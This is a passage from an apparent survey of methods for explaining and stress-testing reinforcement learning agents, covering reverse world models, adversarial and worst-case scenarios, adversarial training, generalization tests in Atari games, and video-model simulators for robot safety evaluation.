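Singh and colleagues present the reverse model's output as a state in which the policy would have chosen b. The training does not guarantee this. The argument and example below are not from their paper, but they follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an effect back to its possible causes. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, derive the formula for backward models in general. Leaving out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is:

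p(x | s′, b) ∝ d(x) · π(b | x) · p(s′ | x, b)

The probability of an earlier state x depends on how often the agent visited x, how often it chose b there, and how likely b was to lead from x to s′. Only the second factor concerns the agent's preference, and very frequent visits to x can outweigh it.

Suppose b can lead to s′ from only two states, A and B, and is equally likely to do so from either.

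| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits | 90% | 10% |
| How often the agent chooses b there | 10% | 80% |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Probability from a perfect reverse model | 53% | 47% |

The agent favours b only in B, yet the reverse model ranks A first. A user who saw A and rebuilt the surroundings to match would see the agent do something other than b nine times out of ten. The user asked where the agent would have chosen b, but the model was trained to estimate where the agent probably came from. More training data would not help, because 53% is already the correct estimate.

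The two questions have similar answers when the agent rarely takes actions it doesn't favour. If the agent chose b in A only 1% of the time, A's probability would fall to about 10%. But the replay buffer also contains actions from earlier in training, when the policy was worse. In Hafner and colleagues' version, the buffer holds up to five million steps, and most of each training batch comes from random points in it. The middle term therefore averages over many past policies instead of describing the finished one. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) raises the same difficulty for agents that learn from backward models, and suggests such a model may take many episodes to forget early behaviour.

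The reverse model might also return the agent's actual state, since s′ is defined as the state b would have led to from there. This could happen if the agent had sometimes chosen b in that state during training, and the explanation would then show the user only what they had just seen. It was unlikely in the coffee study because the altered worlds never appeared in the training data.

An explainer could fix most of this with one check. It would draw several candidates from the reverse model, run the finished policy on each, and keep only those in which b is the most probable action. The check would reject A and keep B. RACCER similarly discards states in which the policy chooses the wrong action. From the remaining candidates, the explainer could pick the one closest to the real situation, because nothing in the reverse model keeps that difference small.

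The check is more complicated with DreamerV3 because the actor uses h, the summary of the agent's history, as well as the current image. The same image can therefore lead to different actions after different histories. The explainer would need to supply a plausible history or, better, put the agent in the altered world and let it run. Singh and colleagues do not report either check.

Checking can't help if the reverse model never proposes a suitable state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model proposes only situations like those in the training data, and that world models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. A user who wants the agent to do something unusual may be asking about those parts. Singh and colleagues suggest having the agent explore more widely during training.

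### Changing the world

Other researchers have looked for a world in which the agent does what somebody expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a taxi that drives somewhere else before it picks up its passenger. Their program changes one rule of the environment at a time, retrains the agent, and checks whether it now behaves as expected. When the taxi can drive through walls, it still makes the detour. When it no longer needs fuel, it goes straight to the passenger, so the reason for the detour was fuel.

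The same method would work on the frozen lake. A perfect player chooses left at C, which would puzzle someone who expected it to go down towards the goal. If the program made the ice non-slippery and retrained the agent, the agent would choose down, so the slipping explains why it chose left.

This requires a new round of training for every rule the program tries. It also explains why an agent *learned* to behave as it does, which is less useful to someone whose agent is already trained. If the user removed the need for fuel, the old taxi might keep visiting the fuel station until somebody retrained it.

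In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have the user change the environment instead of correcting the agent. In their example, an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model of the task doesn't include the rug. The user can move the rug. To choose a change, the user looks at sample runs and picks the one that prevents the most damage for the least effort. The agent then recomputes its policy and provides new runs. If it can no longer do its job, or the damage is no smaller, the user undoes the change and tries another. They note that companies already do this, citing Amazon, which covered the skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots.

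Their agent can adapt to each change, but the robot with the pallet has a fixed policy. A user can steer an agent with a fixed policy by changing its surroundings only if the change appears in the agent's state and the policy behaves sensibly in the altered surroundings. The frozen-lake agent fails the first condition because its state is only its position. Singh and colleagues say users can steer an agent this way if its policy is robust, but the agents in their study were brittle by design.

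They acknowledge that they did not directly study whether people could use the explanations to correct an agent. In the coffee study, the problem would have been easy to fix once diagnosed, because putting the cow back where it came from undoes it. With the pallet, nobody has tampered with anything, so the user has to work out which difference matters, make the change, and hope that the policy responds as the picture suggests.

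Earlier robot studies had tested whether people could work out how to fix a failure. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* asked participants to suggest a solution as well as name the cause. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) compared two types of explanation for a robot that picks up and places objects, and measured whether people chose the right remedy. People chose significantly better when the explanation included the context of the failure than when it covered only the failed action or when they got no explanation.

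What counts as acting on an explanation is also debatable. From their interviews, Mansi and colleagues catalogued 60 kinds of action that people might take in response to an AI system. Of the actions they counted, 2,190 were changes of mind, such as understanding the model better or setting new expectations, 270 took place in the outside world, such as consulting a colleague, and 200 were interactions with the system. By this broad definition, the people who diagnosed the coffee-making agents had already acted. But the claim that users can control an agent by rearranging its surroundings depends on action in the outside world, which was much rarer, and the interviewees only described what they would do.

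Singh and colleagues presented their work at a workshop in 2025, and as of November 2026 no replication or direct follow-up appears to have been published. The missing experiment would show people the pictures, let them change one thing in the agent's world, run the agent again, and count how often it does what they wanted. A comparison group given ordinary training images would show whether the reverse model was responsible for any success. The experiment would also expose any picture of a state like A, because the agent would usually fail to act as the picture suggested.

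## What is the worst that could happen under this policy?

Users deciding whether to rely on an agent need to know how it fails as well as why it acts as it does. Researchers look for failures by giving the agent an opponent, which may control chance events in the environment, override some of the agent's actions or falsify what it observes. All three kinds of opponent can produce adversarial explanations in the broad sense.

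The word "adversarial" also has two unrelated uses in this literature. Huber and colleagues trained their screen generator with an "adversarial loss", which serves only to make the generated screens realistic. *When AI Persuades* (2026) uses "adversarial explanation" to mean a plausible but misleading argument that leads people to trust a wrong answer.

### A greater distance or a false reading

The car in the earlier example brakes 10 metres from an obstacle, but at the same speed it would not brake at 16 metres. Suppose the obstacle is still 10 metres away but a faulty sensor reports 16. The policy receives the same speed and distance as it would if the obstacle were really 16 metres away, so it does not brake, and the car may crash.

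An obstacle that really is 16 metres away is a counterfactual state. The false reading is an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered input that makes a model go wrong. Both are solutions to the same mathematical problem, finding the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Wachter and colleagues therefore described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

They still saw two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. Adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many inputs, while a useful counterfactual changes only a few, and they doubted that the altered images were "possible worlds". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make an image classifier fail, and altered images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Browne and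 Swift argue that the important question is whether the altered quantities mean anything to a person. For example, a person can understand a change in income on a loan application, but not a change in pixel values.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) distinguishes the two differently. Only an adversarial example has to make the model wrong. If a program that reads handwritten digits never made a mistake, we could still explain its decisions by altering a 3 until it became a 9, but nobody could fool it. People can also deceive a model with quantities they understand, as in one of Freiesleben's examples, where an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does.

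Freiesleben's definition relies on a correct label, which an agent's state does not have. A natural substitute is to call an altered input adversarial if it makes the agent choose a worse action for its actual situation. By that standard, the false reading is adversarial and the greater distance is not, even though the policy receives the same input in both cases.

A counterfactual state shows a user what the policy responds to, while an adversarial example shows how small an input error can cause a bad action but often gives no reason that a person could put into words. When an agent works from images, the same search may return either. Olson and colleagues note that an agent can give the desired action a high probability on a screen with changes nobody can see, so they tested their screens on people. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk,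 Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two purposes are equivalent, and calculates limits on how much their results can differ.

### An opponent that controls the ice

An agent can also fail through bad luck, even when none of its inputs are false. Saulières and colleagues use three *scenarios* to show users how luck can affect what happens. Each starts from the same state and lists what happens over the next k steps, with the policy choosing every action.

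- The most-probable scenario is the sequence with the highest probability.
- The best-case scenario ends with the highest reward.
- The worst-case scenario ends with the lowest reward.

A worst case may be too far-fetched to be useful, so the definition can exclude events that are unlikely compared with the most likely event at the same step. A next state s′ remains possible if

p(s′ | s, a) / p* ≥ α

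where p* is the probability of the most likely next state and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. A second threshold, β, does the same for the actions of a policy that chooses partly at random.

In one test problem, the wind pushes a drone right with probability 0.4, up with 0.3, down with 0.2 and left with 0.1. If α is 0.5, the scenario can include every push except left, because the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely push is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The most likely event always has a ratio of 1, so at least one event remains.

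This threshold applies to each step separately, so it would allow six downward pushes in a row, even though that would happen only once in 15,625 attempts. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes an approach, introduced by Heger in 1994, that ignores very low total rewards if their overall probability is below a threshold. That would exclude a very unlikely sequence even if each of its steps were fairly ordinary.

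### Why the exact worst case is hard to find

Each slide on the frozen lake has three possible results, so there are up to 243 sequences of five slides and almost 3.5 billion sequences of twenty. A program can still find the worst one quickly by working backwards, because it only has to keep track of a few cells. This becomes difficult when the state has to record much more than a position.

Saulières and colleagues prove this by turning a well-known puzzle into a scenario. The puzzle is to find a clique, a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. In the scenario, the agent doesn't try to move, but the environment moves it at random along the network's links, and the state records every point it has visited. The reward is the number of links the visited points still lack to form a clique of k + 1 points. It can reach zero, its worst value, after k steps only if the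 starting point belongs to a clique of that size. Computer scientists believe that the time needed to find a clique rises steeply with its size, whatever the method. A fast method for finding every worst case would also find cliques, so it probably doesn't exist.

The researchers therefore settle for an approximation, in which the environment is itself a reinforcement learning agent.

1. They keep the original agent's policy fixed.
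2. The environment's state consists of the agent's position and the action the agent has just chosen. Its own actions are the three slides that the ice allows.
3. A hostile environment receives a reward of 1 when the agent falls into a hole, −1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. A favourable environment receives the same rewards as the agent.
4. The environment learns by the same method as the agent, which is Q-learning on the lake.
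5. To produce a scenario, the agent and the trained environment take turns for k steps. For the most-probable scenario, the program simply picks a most likely result at each step.

The hostile environment is penalised when the agent reaches the goal, so if it cannot make the agent fall, it does better by keeping the agent wandering. On the small map, the agent chooses down at C, so the hostile environment can get a reward of 1 by sliding the agent to the right, into the hole. With a discount of 0.9, the slide that brings the agent to C is worth 0.9, the one before that 0.81 and the one before that 0.73. The environment can follow these values to push an agent from the cell below S to the hole. From the same cell, the favourable environment takes the agent to the goal in five slides, the fewest possible.

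In the drone problem, four drones try to cover as much of a 10 by 10 grid as possible without hitting trees or each other. Their neural network policy averaged 11.69 out of a possible 12 points at the end of training. From one starting arrangement, however, the hostile wind made two drones crash and left the other two badly placed, while the favourable wind produced perfect coverage in five steps.

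### How bad is the approximate worst case?

Saulières and colleagues checked the approximations by generating 10,000 random scenarios from each starting point. The hostile score is the share of these that were no worse than the hostile scenario, and the favourable score is the share that were no better than the favourable one, so 1 is the best score for both. The probable score is the distance between the probable scenario's outcome and the average outcome, so 0 is best.

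| Scenario | 4×4 lake (7 starts) | 8×8 lake (20 starts) | Drones (30 starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1 | 0.828 | 0.936 |
| Favourable | 1 | 0.824 | 0.919 |
| Probable | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.034 |

The researchers attribute the lower scores on the large lake to starting points in a region the agent had rarely explored. The method's warnings may therefore be least reliable where the agent has the least experience.

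A hostile score of 1 means only that no random scenario was worse. On the small lake, 10,000 samples are enough to include almost all 243 sequences. But one drone can meet 4,096 wind sequences in six steps, and four drones far more, so both the hostile wind and the random check could miss a rare disaster. The lake scores also depend partly on the agent's own estimates. Many five-step scenarios end on plain ice, with no reward, so the researchers added a fraction of the agent's highest action value in the final cell.

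A worst-case scenario also doesn't show how likely it is. Suppose the only mistake in the agent's policy is the arrow at C. From the cell below S, the hostile ice can put this agent in a hole in four slides. It can put a perfect player in a hole in five, by way of the cell between the two holes. The two scenarios look almost the same, although the first agent fails about twice as often when crossing from the start cell. The most-probable scenario adds little here, because the program has to pick one of many equally likely ones.

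The opponent is most informative when it fails. Saulières and colleagues designed a 7 by 7 map on which a good policy can avoid every hole. Their opponent, a hostile environment, never received a reward there and so learned nothing. They consider this strong evidence that the agent's policy is good. In a larger problem, the opponent might also fail because it hasn't trained enough.

The method works only in environments that involve chance and, so far, only with policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It also assumes that the range of possible events is known, whereas *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* accounts for the worst values that uncertain probabilities might have. Saulières and colleagues did not test the scenarios on users.

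### An opponent that overrides the agent

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial explanation" to mean a comparison of an agent's normal behaviour with its behaviour under disturbance. The system extends CAPS, which uses graphs of grouped states.

1. Two networks learn from the agent's behaviour. One estimates the future reward of each action, Q_task(s, a). The other, Q_risk(s, a), estimates the future cost of breaking safety rules. It works like an action value, with costs in place of rewards.
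2. The program records 500 attempts and draws the graph, adding the average reward and risk to each group of states.
3. It marks the states where the agent's chosen action has a risk above a threshold. It then runs another 500 attempts, makes the agent take harmful actions in some of those states and draws a second graph.
4. A developer compares the two graphs to see where the disturbance leads to danger.
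5. The developer can then add a safety patch. Whenever the risk of the agent's chosen action exceeds a limit, a separate policy trained only for safety chooses instead. The original policy needs no retraining, and a new graph shows which policy makes each decision.

Suppose that each fall into a hole on the lake counts as 1, with no discount. For an otherwise perfect player, the risk at C is then 0.24 for left and 0.41 for down. Each risk is 1 minus the action's value, because every crossing ends at the goal or in a hole. Estimating risk separately from value becomes useful when an agent can stay safe without finishing its task, or can reach a large reward by a dangerous route.

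Shefin and colleagues tested the system on simulated agents that steer towards a goal past obstacles. Disturbing the agent at half of the risky states reduced its safety by about 72%, and the best patch prevented most of the damage. Because the opponent forces the harmful actions, these failures show where a wrong action would be dangerous, but not that the agent's own policy would choose it. The patch and the graph also rely on the same risk estimate, so if the estimate misses a danger, the graph will not show it and the patch will not prevent it.

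The estimates were often inaccurate. The next table compares the graphs with five versions of the agent. AdvExRL and RRL-MF add a separate safety policy, while SQRL learns the task and safety together.

| Agent | Actions the graph predicted | Error in risk | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, disturbed | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
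| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The graphs predicted only about a third of the three protected agents' actions. The paper's introduction gives the error in risk as less than 33.5%, even under disturbance, but only AdvExRL's error was that low. The graphs were better at identifying which policy was in charge, with 59.2% correct for AdvExRL and 94.7% for RRL-MF. The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because RRL-MF left most decisions to the original policy.

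### What 270 people learned from the graphs

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people and divided them into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanations and three protected agents. The explanations were the reward and risk values alone, the plain CAPS graph, and xSRL, which combines them. Everyone watched videos of the agent succeeding normally, failing under disturbance, and succeeding under disturbance with protection. They then answered three questions about both the disturbed agent without protection and the protected one: what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

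| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agent | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Values alone | 48.14% | 68.88% |
| Plain graph | 60.37% | 73.7% |
| xSRL | 60.37% | 77.4% |

For the unprotected agent, xSRL did exactly as well as the plain graph, so adding reward and risk did not help in the case where a user most needs to recognise danger. For the protected agents, its lead was 10 more correct answers out of 270. The paper presents the result as confirmation that the combination works best, but its main text reports no significance test for that difference.

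xSRL's entire lead over the plain graph comes from one agent, RRL-MF. With AdvExRL, xSRL scored 81.1% and the plain graph 80%, and with SQRL they scored 72.2% and 73.3%. With RRL-MF, xSRL scored 78.9%. The paper reports 40.2% for the plain graph with RRL-MF, but this is inconsistent with the plain graph's reported average of 73.7%, which implies about 67.8%.

Participants also had to say which of two agents was safer, the protected one or the unprotected one.

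| Protected agent | Values alone | Plain graph | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83.33% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 76.67% | 80% | 83.33% |

With AdvExRL, 21 of 30 people chose correctly using xSRL and 25 of 30 using the plain graph. This difference is too small to show that the extra numbers did harm, but there is no sign in the study that they helped with this choice. Across all three agents, 81% chose correctly with xSRL and 84% with the plain graph.

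The study had no control group that answered the questions without an explanation. Participants had already seen videos of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding, so many of them might have been able to answer from the videos alone. The first three questions tested whether people understood the agent, but the paper presents the answers as evidence of trust.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the safety mechanism itself. It uses example cases and a hierarchy of small decision trees to show which states and actions are risky and what would follow from an unsafe action. Its user study is still to come.

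### An opponent that changes what the agent sees

The car with the faulty sensor faces an opponent of another kind, one that leaves the world alone and changes only the agent's view of it. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, use such changes to look for weaknesses before anybody relies on a system. They require three things of a realistic test:

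- The false observation must describe a situation that could occur.
- It should alter only a few inputs, as a faulty sensor might.
- Changes with severe effects should be rare.

The agents play a strategy game in which they must discover a network's structure. The researchers falsify one item of an agent's observation at one step. If this changes the agent's action, they let the game continue normally and compare the final result with that of an undisturbed game.

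A different action is not always a worse one, so a test needs to follow the game to the end instead of only counting changed actions. In one test, a false item in the first two steps tended to improve the agent's result, while the same item did the most harm in the middle of the game.

Bissey and colleagues also map the policy's internal representations and colour the map by how much a false observation affects the result. The agent was most vulnerable in sparse regions of the map, which probably correspond to situations it rarely met in training. Some of the false observations change facts that an expert would ignore. If the agent reacts to one of these, a developer learns that it depends on something irrelevant, as did the robot that responded to the colour of a pallet. The framework is meant for researchers and operators, but the paper does not test whether the maps help them.

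### What hardening does to the other actions

A developer who finds such weaknesses may harden the agent through *adversarial training*, which trains it to keep the same action when its observation changes slightly. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this damages the agent's value estimates for the actions it does not choose. Korkmaz calls these values "counterfactual", a narrower sense of the word than in counterfactual states or trajectories.

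One common method adds a penalty to the usual Q-learning error. For each state s, the penalty is

max [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest value in the real state s, a is any other action, and ŝ is any observation within a small distance ε of s. The penalty is large when a slight disturbance could give another action a higher value than a*. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the value of a* or lowering the value of its closest competitor, even if the new values are inaccurate.

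Korkmaz illustrates the effect with an environment that has two states and three actions. The numbers below satisfy the conditions of that example.

| Action in one state | True value | Value after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Second-best | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Worst | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The same action ranks second in both states, so its value falls. The worst action in one state is the best in the other, and its value rises in both because the states share parameters. The agent still chooses the right action, but it now ranks the other two in the wrong order. Korkmaz proves that this kind of distortion can give a lower total training error than the true values. The proof covers a simple case in which values are linear functions of the state, and it does not show that the problem always occurs.

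The experiments test larger agents on three Atari games. Korkmaz makes each agent take its second-ranked action in a randomly chosen share of states and measures the loss in performance, then does the same with its lowest-ranked action. If the agent's values are in the right order, the lowest-ranked action should reduce performance more. The figures are averages over all shares of states, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the lowest possible score).

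| Game | Standard: second-ranked | Standard: lowest-ranked | Hardened: second-ranked | Hardened: lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

The standard agents had the order right in all three games, though only by a small margin in Freeway. The hardened agents reversed it in all three and also overestimated the value of their best action. They still scored about as well as the standard agents in ordinary play, so a user who only watched them would not notice these errors.

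The test does not exactly match the definition of an action value, which assumes one departure from the policy, because it forces many in the same game. Korkmaz also concludes that hardened agents give random values to the actions they reject, but the evidence shows only a wrong order between two ranks in three games.

Korkmaz did not test any explanations, but many what-if methods use the agent's values for rejected actions, including COViz, HIGHLIGHTS and RACCER. COViz simulates the second-best action, so with a hardened agent it might show a poor alternative and make the agent's choice look better than it was. An accurate simulator would still show the consequences of a given action correctly, but that doesn't help if the method picks the wrong action to simulate.

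However, hardening might make counterfactual states easier to read. If no change smaller than ε can alter the agent's action, a search for a state where the agent acts differently has to make a larger change, which a person is more likely to see. The same training could therefore improve answers about a different situation but worsen answers about a different action.

An explainer can train a separate network to estimate the rewards that follow each action under the finished policy, instead of relying on the agent's own value estimates. Shefin and colleagues describe such a network for xSRL, but suggest reusing the agent's estimates when it already has them. If a hardened agent's estimates are distorted, reusing them would distort the explanation too.

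## Do the agent's surroundings match what it learned to expect?

If somebody moves a hole on the frozen lake, the agent still chooses the same action in each square, even if one of those actions now leads into the hole. So its success rate is evidence only about lakes like the one it trained on.

*Validity of the surroundings* is how well an agent's actual or test environment matches the one its policy or test assumes. It involves three separate questions.

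| Question | How the answer could be no on the frozen lake |
|---|---|
| Does the place of use resemble the place of training? | The real lake has an extra hole |
| Is the test environment a faithful stand-in for the real one? | The practice lake is less slippery than the real one |
| Is the learned simulator itself accurate? | The simulator lets the agent walk across a hole |

The answers to these three questions can differ. An agent may do perfectly in an exact copy of its training world and fail everywhere it is actually used. A simulator that gets many details wrong may still show correctly which of two agents is better. Researchers study all three questions by deliberately changing the agent's surroundings, but what they check afterwards depends on the question.

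### One filled line

In Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man, the player moves along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it covers each segment, and dies if it touches one of five enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a version of the game whose board they could change before play began. When they filled in one segment, a trained agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, even though the change had brought it slightly closer to finishing the level.

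Such a change keeps the game's rules and appearance, and researchers don't choose it to make the agent fail. Unlike an adversarial example, it alters the state of the game. No sequence of moves from the usual start leads to this board, so the agent can't have seen it in training. RACCER avoids unreachable states, but Witty and colleagues find them useful because they help show whether an agent has learned the game or only its usual route through it.

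The researchers also added a segment, shifted an enemy, removed up to four enemies and started the player in a different place. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting places, where it mostly stood still and often ended the game without covering any segments. Its value estimates were roughly right in the normal game but too high in the altered ones, so they did not reveal how poorly it would do.

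A lower score could also mean that the altered board is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each kind of altered board. For four of the five changes, these agents earned 74% to 94% of the original agent's usual reward, so those boards were not much harder. When enemies were missing, even an agent trained on such boards earned only 14%, so the original agent's poor play there is weaker evidence that it failed to generalise.

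More varied training helped most. An agent that began every training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much on the altered boards.

### An agent that seemed to hide

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that their Amidar agent seemed to have tactics for avoiding enemies, such as hiding in one spot until they passed or dodging onto another level of the board. But when the researchers removed an enemy, which should have made avoiding them easier, the agent played erratically and scored less on average. It did worse as they removed more enemies.

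Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent used the enemies as a signal for what to do next. This is plausible because Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so their positions work like a clock. But the test shows that the policy as a whole was brittle. It didn't isolate the hiding, and it relied on the change that Witty and colleagues had the weakest evidence for.

The researchers then built an interface to show users this brittleness. A graph tracks two measures during the game: the error in the agent's value estimates, and the distance between the network's internal representations of the current state and the nearest training state. A "what if" panel shows how the agent would do if somebody added a segment, filled one in or moved the player. A border is green if the agent would still earn over 75% of its usual reward, and red otherwise.

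In a study with 18 people, those who had this interface rated their trust in the agent at 3.32 out of 5 on average, against 2.6 for those who saw only the game. The abstract calls this increase statistically significant, but the reported p-value is 0.058, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. Ratings of "user acceptance" did differ significantly (4.02 against 2.67), but participants were rating whether the interface helps people understand how the agent performs in different conditions, and only one group had a panel about that. The interface barely improved people's predictions of how well the agent would do.

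### Testing what a saliency map suggests

People also read strategies into the highlighting on saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Only three of these had any further experimental support. The researchers then took three hypotheses that saliency maps had suggested, changed the game, and made new maps.

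| Hypothesis | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at a gap in the bricks | Move the bricks sideways | Highlighting of the gap depended on its location |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Play suffered to different degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed |
| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Highlighting hardly changed |

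A saliency method also alters the input, for example by blurring a patch of the screen, but the result may be an image the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself, so the agent always saw a screen the game could produce.

The score test is the most informative. The maps correctly marked the score as relevant, but they couldn't distinguish changes that badly hurt the agent's play from changes that did little harm. The other two tests measured only what the maps highlighted, so they weaken the maps as evidence, but the agents might still have aimed at gaps or avoided nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

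### Searching for critical situations

A user may not have a hypothesis to start with. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for situations that could suggest one. They train a generator on 10,000 screens from the agent's play, so that it can draw a screen from a point x in a space of 100 dimensions. Training gives extra weight to the parts of the screen that most affect the agent, because otherwise the generator tends to leave out small but vital objects, such as the ball in Pong. The search then looks for the x that minimises

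T(agent's output for the screen drawn from x) + α R(x)

T defines what the user is looking for. It can favour states where even the best action has a low value, where one action is much better than another, or where the agent gives a particular action a high value. R keeps x close to the points on which the generator trained, and α sets how much this counts. Unlike the method of Olson and colleagues, this search doesn't have to stay close to an original screen.

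Rupprecht and colleagues generated such screens for 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. For each action in Seaquest, they looked for states in which the agent gave that action a high value. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed a submarine that was almost out of oxygen and could be saved only by going up. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air. When they then watched it play several games, it died mainly from suffocation.

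The driving agent trained in a world where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers generated 16 scenes with a low expected reward. The scenes included traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how serious it is to hit someone. But the generator had trained on scenes from the same world, so it may have been unable to generate a near-collision. The researchers therefore tested the agent in a world where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran people over.

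The generator's errors are another reason to run such a test. When agents played from redrawn screens instead of real ones, their average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert.

### Starting from an unfamiliar room

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that steers the agent into new states instead of generating them. The method pauses the agent at a random moment and lets a second policy, built for exploration, take it somewhere it would not normally go. It then returns control to the agent and records what the agent does. Every state in the resulting videos is reachable, at least in the training environment.

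Whether the videos help depends on how the place of use differs from the place of training.

| Difference | Should the videos help? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts in a different but reachable place | Yes |
| The agent starts in a place it could not reach in training | Probably not |
| A wall is missing, but the agent's network hardly registers the change | Yes |
| Actions have different effects everywhere | Probably not |
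| Actions have different effects in a few places | Yes, for what the agent does afterwards |

The researchers tested only the first kind of difference, in a grid of four connected rooms. Participants watched ten videos of an agent that had trained in one room. In the first task, they saw it start in another room and picked its real behaviour from three possible continuations, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Those who had watched it in unfamiliar places were right 36% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had seen moments when it was most certain of its action and 4% for those who had seen random recordings. The improvement was statistically significant, but each group had only ten people. The other videos had never shown the agent in the new room and seem to have misled people, so the main benefit of the new method was that it avoided misleading them.

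In the second task, participants judged whether an agent would succeed from a given position. The three groups scored 69%, 64% and 63%, with no significant difference. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, anyone who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%.

### A stand-in for a real robot

Researchers can test a game-playing agent directly in an altered game, but testing a robot around knives or people's hands is slow and dangerous, so engineers look for a substitute. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main options. A physics-based simulator needs a carefully prepared model of every object and has trouble with soft things such as cloth. A video world model, which learns from recordings to generate what a camera would see next, can handle soft objects, but it sometimes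 makes things appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) turned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 into a simulator for a two-armed robot. The robot's policy had learned from human demonstrations rather than rewards, but testing the policy only requires running it, so the same approach could work for a reinforcement learning agent.

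1. An image editor changes a photograph of the robot's table, for example by adding a toy or a hand.
2. A version of Veo generates matching views for the robot's other three cameras.
3. The policy receives these pictures and an instruction, and chooses its next movements.
4. Veo generates what the cameras would show as the robot moves, and the policy responds to the new pictures.
5. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

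The researchers checked the simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real robots, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks. It ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes, but success rates were lower in simulation than on the real robots. The simulator is therefore more useful for choosing a policy than for estimating how often that policy will work.

The researchers also rebuilt edited scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though over only a few conditions. The videos also showed the policy reaching for a familiar banana when told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl.

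For safety tests, the researchers chose scenes where nobody could tell from the picture and the instruction alone whether the robot would do harm. The simulated robot touched a person's hand beside a red block when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and closed a laptop with scissors still on it when told to close the laptop. The researchers then staged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The paper presents these as examples and doesn't say how many simulated dangers failed to reappear, so it doesn't show how often the simulator raises a false alarm.

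### Steering towards the spill

The same action can have several outcomes, and a simulator that generates one video may miss a rare accident. *STRESSDREAM*, from Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), searches for the accident. Many video models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a video. Once the scene and the robot's movements are fixed, the starting noise alone determines what happens. The method adjusts that noise, which has 57,600 numbers in the robot-arm model, to increase this score:

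log p(yes) − log p(no) + plausibility

The two probabilities come from asking a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images and video, whether the video matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill". The plausibility term falls if the adjusted numbers stop looking like random noise, for instance if they become too large or form a pattern. Without this term, the search tends to produce impossible videos.

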